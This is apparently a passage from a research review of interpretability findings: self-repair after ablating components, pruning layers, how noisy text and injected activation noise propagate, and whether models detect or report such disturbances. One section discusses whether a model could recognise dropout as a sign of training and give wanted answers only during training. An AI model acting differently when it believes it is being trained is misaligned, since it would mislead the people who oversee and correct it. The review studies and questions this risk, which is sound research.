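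Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite verdict and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line,

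$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights because they always oppose the core's signal, but less strongly as it weakens. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. That is less than Rushing and Nanda's result would suggest, but replacing a neuron's value with the one it takes for the opposite verdict doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deletion does.

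The two accounts may describe some of the same heads. A unit with $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is removed and 1 when it is reversed. It would look dormant even though its response is gradual and fixed in advance. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Because most of the evidence for the line comes from one true/false task, other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

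The scale $\lambda$ also shows that deletion isn't always neutral. If a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, the halfway point is 5, and zero is five times as far from it as 4 is. Setting the neuron to zero therefore strongly signals that the statement is false instead of removing the signal.

### Less repair in larger models

How much a model repairs may depend on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They deleted name-retrieving heads until the heads' lost direct contribution reached 0.5 logits, then divided the repair into three parts:

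$$\text{harm} = \text{lost contribution} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{rescaling}.$$

Release comes from heads that normally push down the name the model is about to predict and that push less when the retrieved signal is weaker. Backup is the net change in all the other heads and MLP blocks. In GPT-2 XL, for example, deleting ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from backup, 0.32 from release and the remaining 0.14 from rescaling. For the smallest and largest Pythia models, the results were:

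| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost direct contribution | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fall in the model's margin | −0.05 (a slight gain) | 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the loss left after release | 27% | nearly 90% |

The small model had more suppression to remove, and a head that subtracts 0.2 logits can restore at most 0.2 when it stops. Backup from other heads was also weaker in the large models. The same trend appeared in the OPT family and when Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads to 4 bits or pruned heads. A compression method that is nearly harmless in a small model may therefore do real damage to a larger one. These results cover only one well-studied skill, so they don't establish that large models repair themselves less in general.

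### What a small effect can prove

Because of self-repair, a small change after removing a part is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. This problem may be worst for the parts that matter most, since McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Someone who ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by deleting them one at a time would underrate both the heads that copy the name and their backups.

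Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to separate important parts from unimportant ones, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. If one head contributes 100 times as much as another, removing it still does 30 times as much damage as removing the other, even after a 70% repair. This argument holds when repair is partial, but not when it is nearly complete, as it is for the three name-copying heads.

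Measuring direct effects can't replace ablation either. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because they mainly prepare input for later layers. To show more convincingly that a part is unimportant, researchers would need to delete it while holding later parts at their normal outputs, then delete it along with possible backups, using varied texts.

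If the goal is only to make a model smaller, a part with a good backup can be removed. Pruning the backup as well causes problems, though it may have looked just as useless while the first part was still there.

### Layers that cancel their neighbours

Compensation also happens in undamaged models. For example, Patrawala and colleagues found partial reversal between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). They measured the cosine similarity between what layers $i$ and $i+1$ add to the residual stream for the same token, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If two additions have the same length and a similarity of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

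A similarity below −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero for two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 7B, the reversals were absent after 5% of training but visible after 21%, so the model learns them. They come mainly from the MLP blocks, which oppose both the previous MLP block and the attention heads in their own layer.

To see what the next layer removes, the researchers estimated how it would respond to a small extra push in each direction. A response of −1 cancels the push, and a response of 0.5 increases it by half. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses along the strongest components of the earlier layer's addition clustered around these two values. In other cases, they clustered around zero. The next layer seems to delete some components and strengthen others instead of shrinking everything equally. But the fifty components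 examined in each case held only a little more than 15% of the variance, so most of the addition remains unexplained.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose and reject", in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has gathered more context through attention, removes the wrong ones. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would remove those that do not fit. Consistent with this, reversals were more common at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and became more frequent later in long texts.

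They did not test the hypothesis directly, and a layer that only kept features from growing too strong could produce similar reversals. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to identify the deleted components and check whether they represent concepts that are wrong in that context.

If the hypothesis is right, an SAE trained on one layer will find both features that last and proposals that the next layer will delete. This could help explain an earlier finding that more than half of an SAE's active features seemed irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, might do better because they can represent the deletion as part of the layer's computation.

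The reversals also affect lesion experiments. When the researchers removed what one layer had added from the next layer's input, the next layer often added some of it back, most strongly in early layers. The researchers caution that this may be ordinary self-repair with a different cause.

### Choosing layers to prune

Engineers need a way to choose which layers to delete without testing every combination. *From Entropy Rate to Redundancy*, a 2025 paper, scores each layer by how well the activations of neighbouring layers predict its own. A highly predictable layer supposedly adds little and can be removed. Pruning RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, by this score preserved its accuracy on the GLUE language-understanding tasks and did better than three other methods. The scores peaked in the middle layers, which fits the deletion experiments.

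*Skip-It?* (2025) points out that each layer is a deterministic function of the one before, so the exact conditional entropy $H(X_\ell \mid X_{\ell-1})$ is little help in deciding whether a layer is predictable enough to skip. A simple predictor can still give a useful score by measuring how far a layer departs from an easy rule. But neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, which partly explains high predictability, and the small unpredictable part may determine the model's answer.

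Other entropy measures lead to different choices of which layers to prune. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) found that entropy in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B fell over the first three layers and then rose until the last. It concludes that the later layers mostly expand information already present and are better candidates for pruning. But rising entropy does not show that a layer is unnecessary, and Lad and colleagues found the final layers fragile.

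A pruning score is worth using only if it works better than simple alternatives. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) tests this by skipping the highest-scoring layers, without retraining, and comparing the damage with that from skipping random layers or the last few.

### Are the middle layers essential?

Deletion experiments suggest that the middle layers are the most removable, but synergy measures place the model's core there. If the middle heads hold information that exists only in their combination, deleting one whole layer of them should destroy much of that information.

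One proposed answer is that easy tests don't reveal the damage. Predicting the next word of a web page may seldom require the integration that the core is supposed to provide. The competition mathematics results, where noise in the most synergistic heads did the most harm, seem to support this. Work on compression also suggests that a single overall score may not reveal damage. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which perplexity did not reflect failures on knowledge-intensive tasks and in which accuracy stayed stable even though some answers had changed from right to wrong.

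The mathematics experiment is hard to compare with deleting a single layer, though. It disturbed a quarter of all heads, whereas deleting one layer of a 32-layer model removes about 3% of them. Long solutions are also sensitive to damage anywhere in the model, because one wrong token can spoil the rest. A fall in mathematics scores would be better evidence for the core if damaging early or late layers lowered those scores less than damaging the core does, while changing ordinary predictions by the same amount.

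The conflict could also come from the synergy scores, which may be high only because the middle heads are steady and independent of one another. If so, deleting a few of them would not remove anything the others depend on.

Compensation is a third explanation, and it doesn't depend on task difficulty. If middle layers can stand in for one another, the model can lose any one of them with little harm, but not several at once. Similarly, deleting the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small seemed to do little harm until researchers deleted their backup heads too. Single-layer deletions therefore can't show whether the model can do without the middle layers as a group.

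## What noisy text does inside a model, and whether models notice noise in their activations

Users routinely give language models text with typos, scanning errors and jumbled sentences, whereas only experimenters delete layers. The noise in such text enters with the tokens and passes through every layer. Researchers can also leave the text intact, add noise to the activations and ask the model whether anything unusual happened.

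### Six kinds of damaged text

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways. They replaced characters at random or with those on neighbouring keys, replaced tokens or words at random, replaced words with synonyms, and shuffled the tokens within one stretch of a passage. They tested four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

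They measured the effect on the output in two ways. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of the passage, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token. The other measure compares the texts that the model generates from the clean and the damaged passage. It counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other and divides by the length of the longer one, so 0 means that the texts are identical. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on clean passages and gave these results on damaged ones:

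| Damage | Change in generated text (30% damaged) | Loss (30% damaged) | Loss (50% damaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.80 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens raised the loss most. When damage from random characters increased from 30% to 50%, the loss fell, although the generated text changed more.

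The likely reason is that the loss includes the altered tokens. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has an average loss of at least $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.8$, however good the model is. Badly garbled words break up into single characters, and guessing among fewer than 100 characters gives a loss of at most about 4.6. Even a model that predicted the original text as well as before would have a loss of about 6.6 with 30% random tokens. More than half of the rise from 3.92 to 8.57 therefore comes from the randomness of the new tokens rather than from damage to the model's ability to predict the original text.

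### Centred kernel alignment

To see how far the damage changed the activations, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $A$ be a table of one layer's activations on the clean passage, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, after subtracting each column's average. Let $\tilde A$ be the same table for the damaged passage. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A^\top \tilde A\rVert^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert\;\lVert \tilde A^\top \tilde A\rVert},$$

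where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. An equivalent method is to list the inner products between all pairs of tokens in each run and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is 1 if the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

A high CKA doesn't guarantee that the model still works. If a disturbance reversed the sign of every activation, CKA would still be 1, although later layers would receive the opposite of every feature. The measure also depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose two independent neurons have variances of 99 and 1. Completely scrambling the second leaves CKA at 0.9999, while scrambling the first lowers it to 0.0001. Chan and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the five dimensions with the highest variance.

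A low CKA can also mislead. A typo may split one token into two, which moves every later token down a row. Each later word is then compared with its neighbour, so CKA falls even if the model has processed the rest of the passage normally. Character errors and typos gave the lowest CKA values, but it is unclear how much of that drop reflects a change inside the model. Shuffled passages, which keep the same number of tokens, had a comparatively high CKA.

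### Heads, neurons and the choice of score

When Chan and colleagues shuffled the tokens in GPT-2's input, attention spread out less in heads that normally attend more strongly to the previous token (a rank correlation of −0.67). It spread out more in heads that more strongly perform induction, which means attending to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (+0.61). This makes sense because shuffling leaves a previous token at every position but breaks up many repeated phrases.

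Chan and colleagues also ran the model on the damaged passages, replacing one attention head's output at a time with its output on the clean passage. The loss recovered most for heads that copy the tokens they attend to. After controlling for a head's layer and the size of its weights, the correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 for passages damaged with random tokens and 0.51 for shuffled passages. These heads may just have a strong influence on the output, so the result does not show that copying itself causes the recovery.

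Neurons seem to help with typos fairly early in the model. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) compared 100 cases where Gemma 2 predicted the right word despite typos to 100 cases where it failed. In the successful cases, more typo-related neurons were active between about 20% and 40% of the way through the model.

The number of altered tokens is a poor guide to the harm. Chan and colleagues compared random replacements with those chosen by HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to find tokens that raise the loss. With up to 30% of tokens replaced at the same positions, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 11.0 under attack and 8.5 with random tokens. A loss of 11.0 is worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Because HotFlip selects for high loss, the change in generated text is a more independent test. The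 difference on that measure was smaller, with 0.64 under attack and 0.57 with random tokens. The attack did more harm by both measures in all six models.

Even the ranking of models by robustness depends on the score. On clean text, the GPT-2 models' average loss was 0.59 higher than the Qwen models'. With 5% random tokens, it was 0.44 higher, so the noise raised GPT-2's loss by 0.15 less than Qwen's. With 30% random tokens, GPT-2's loss rose by 0.86 less, although the intrinsic dimension of its activations changed more. Part of GPT-2's apparent advantage comes from its smaller vocabulary. Qwen2.5's is about three times as large, so its loss on each random token is about $\ln 3 = 1.1$ higher, which accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 0.86.

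### How an injected vector fades

Experiments on activations avoid the problem of changing the text. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and followed what happened in later layers. If $r$ is the normal stream at some layer, $\tilde r$ the disturbed one and $v$ the injected vector, they tracked

$$\cos(\tilde r, r), \qquad \frac{\lVert\tilde r\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}, \qquad \frac{(\tilde r - r)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

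The cosine similarity shows whether the stream still points the same way, the ratio shows whether its length has changed, and the projection shows how much of the disturbance remains along the injected direction. In later layers, the cosine similarity returned towards 1 and the projection decayed roughly exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

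The cosine similarity could recover without any such correction, because the residual stream usually grows longer with depth. Adding a vector of length 6 at right angles to a stream of length 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original stream. If the stream grows to a length of 100 and the added vector doesn't change, the similarity rises to 0.998. The projection onto $v$ avoids this problem, but it would fall to zero if later layers turned the whole disturbance at right angles to $v$, even if the disturbance were as large as before.

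*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of the whole difference, $\lVert\tilde r - r\rVert$, relative to the length of the stream. In Llama-2-7B, random noise with 1% of the stream's length usually grew when added in an early layer and shrank when added in a middle or late one. Noise 100 times smaller grew from every starting layer the paper shows. The stream's growth dilutes large and small noise equally, so it can't explain why only the larger noise shrank.

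This result complicates the explanation that activation plateaus come from a mild S-shaped response in every layer, because such a response should shrink the smallest disturbances most. But a plateau doesn't require every tiny disturbance to shrink, since noise of 0.01% can grow tenfold and still be too small to affect the output. Rounding may also explain part of the result, because 16-bit numbers can't represent changes of 0.01% accurately. Jing and colleagues rule out numerical errors because the shift from growth to absorption is gradual, but rounding errors would also produce a gradual shift.

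Large changes can fade almost completely if they affect only a few directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes an experiment that took a few directions closely tied to the next token and rotated them almost fully away from their original orientation. By the second-to-last layer, they were less than 2 degrees from that orientation in all seven dense models. Mixture-of-experts models recovered less well, and on more varied prompts GPT-OSS 120B still differed by up to about 30 degrees.

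### Finding the disturbed sentence

Although the noise fades, it can still affect a model's answers about it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model processed one chosen sentence, they altered the output of every attention and MLP block, either by adding Gaussian noise or by applying dropout, which sets some numbers to zero at random and scales up the rest to keep the average the same.

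Dropout changes large values more than small ones, while Gaussian noise typically changes all values by about the same amount. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a value of 10 becomes either 0 or 20, and a value of 0.1 becomes either 0 or 0.2. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves both values by about 0.1.

In the first test, the prompt contained two copies of a sentence, labelled A and B, and asked which one the researchers had disturbed. Once the noise was strong enough, all eight models answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. The models also answered easy questions about two different sentences, such as which one was about animals, while one of the sentences was disturbed. At some noise levels, each model located the noise better than chance and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly, so the models were not simply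 choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

Hahami and colleagues found a similar ability with concept vectors. When they added a vector to one of ten sentences, Llama 3.1 8B identified the sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It could do this only if they added the vector in an early layer.

The models might have picked the disturbed sentence because its tokens seemed unlikely. Fornasiere and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the second copy with and without noise. In most models, the noise made the sentence more likely, so choosing the less likely sentence would have given the wrong answer. The control rules out this shortcut, but a model could still use another simple sign of unusual activations. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that the models track how far an activation is from where activations normally lie.

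### Yes-or-no questions

Asking a model whether it detects a disturbance is less reliable, because the disturbance can make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. When Hahami and colleagues added a strong vector in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model seemed to detect it with 97% accuracy. The vector raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked about the disturbance, but by 3.22 when it was asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", so the model had shown no sign of detecting anything.

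Fornasiere and colleagues' models passed a similar control. Without noise, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise level, most models answered "yes" for at least 66% of sentences with dropout and at least 96% of those with Gaussian noise. When asked whether an English sentence was in French, or a similarly clear question, no model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B were worse at detecting noise than the other five.

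### Naming the noise

The models were much worse at identifying whether the noise was dropout or Gaussian. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both types as the noise grew stronger. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout". Its accuracy rose from 95.8% at the weakest noise to 99.0% at the strongest on dropout, and from 4.4% to 14.5% on Gaussian noise. Its average accuracy across the two types rose from 50%, which is chance, to 57%.

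When the options were "masking" and "jitter", its bias almost vanished and it identified Gaussian noise up to 86.7% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 other pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y", and none produced the same pattern. This suggests that the two Qwen models connect the disturbance with the labels' meanings.

Examples helped most of the other models. After seeing up to nine labelled pairs of disturbed sentences, all but Llama 3.1 8B could distinguish the two kinds of noise to some extent, and three averaged above 75%. The two Qwen models learned less well when the labels were swapped, further evidence that they already associated each disturbance with the right name. It should be easy to train a probe to separate the two kinds of noise, but Fornasiere and colleagues can't explain how the models link the difference to words they have learned only from text.

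### Could dropout reveal that a model is in training?

Developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could detect dropout and so recognise that it is being trained. A model that disagreed with the answer its developers wanted might give that answer during training, to avoid having its weights changed, and then answer differently in use. Its behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Models can sometimes recognise training from the text alone, but developers could not remove the clue from dropout by making the prompts more realistic.

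This is possible, but the experiment does not show it. According to the technical reports, developers trained the eight models without dropout, as is now common. The noise in the experiment was also mostly stronger than is usual in training. Only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B began to locate the disturbed sentence at a level clearly below 0.1, the dropout rate used to train GPT-2. Training applies dropout to the whole text, so the model has no undisturbed sentence for comparison. However, a model trained with dropout might learn to recognise weaker noise than these models could. The most useful follow-up would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, and repeat the test on both.

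### Returning to the topic under steering

A model can also respond to a disturbance without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated SAE feature. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. In one answer about probability, it first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation.

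When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The scoring counted only explicit restarts, so it would miss models that drifted back to the topic silently.

To look for the cause, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with either its own answer or an answer to another question. They found 26 SAE features that responded differently to the two kinds of pair. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. The share with a successful restart fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity slightly raised it. The 26 features evidently contribute to restarts, but about three-quarters of the restarts remained without them.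 On 20 new questions, removing them lowered the number of successful restarts only from 12 to 9 in about 240 answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

The model may not need to detect the steering, because it can read its own off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the start of a steered answer to the same model without steering, it restarted the answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved it in about 95% of those. In comparable runs with steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved the answer in half of those, so the steering hindered the correction rather than triggering it.

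Something besides recent on-topic text may help the model stay on topic after a restart. With steering still on, the text after a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead gave the model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without one. McKenzie and colleagues take the gap between 54.5 and 30.4 as a sign that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. But they selected the natural restarts from cases where the model had improved and did not select the continuations this way, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

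### What counts as noticing

Researchers who say a model notices a disturbance may mean that its activations contain a readable signal, that its behaviour changes, or that it reports the disturbance correctly. Each can occur without the others.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a signal inside a model that usually didn't show in its answers. They added a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. But when they applied the output matrix to earlier layers, the injection made "yes" much more likely, most clearly around layer 60 of 64. The effect weakened in the last two or three layers. Adding a document to the prompt about how models might access their earlier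 states raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests why a model might not report a disturbance in its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, some features promote the answer "no" by default, and other features suppress them when an injected vector is present. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised correct reports of an injection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Refusal training may therefore have made the model answer "no" even when it had detected the injection internally.

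Olmo 3.1 32B could also locate a disturbed sentence by the end of its pretraining, but the finished model rarely reported a disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues traced much of this underreporting to training on preferred and rejected answers. That training made the model answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, but did not reduce its ability to locate the noise.

Correct reports don't show that a model monitors its own activations either. Studies usually compare normal and steered activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these prompts as changes to their activations, even when the instructions explained the difference. They seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not where it came from. Singh and colleagues point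 out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could do the same.

### A trace of a suppressed disturbance

Hahami and colleagues' experiments suggest how a model can weaken a disturbance and still carry information about it. When they added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention to that sentence more than to any other. These heads can pass information from the disturbed tokens to the last token, where the model gives its answer. Applying the output matrix to the last token's activation identified the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the added vector faded over the same layers.

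A vector added at layer 20 or later leaves too few layers for this process, which would explain why the model could locate only early disturbances. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that a trace can also remain after the injection ends. They stopped adding the vector before they asked the question, so the model could get information about it only from the stored activations of earlier tokens. When the model chose from a list of nine concepts, its choices provided 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one they had injected.

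Such a trace may be only a leftover effect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that reading an injected concept from a model shows only that the steering still has an effect, not that the model recognises it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The same doubt applies to the 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B. They were 4.4 times as active as usual while the model was off topic and 2.1 times as active after it returned to the question, but the steering was still on. If the researchers switched the steering off as the model returned to the question and the features stayed active, the activity would have to come from the earlier text or from a lasting trace.
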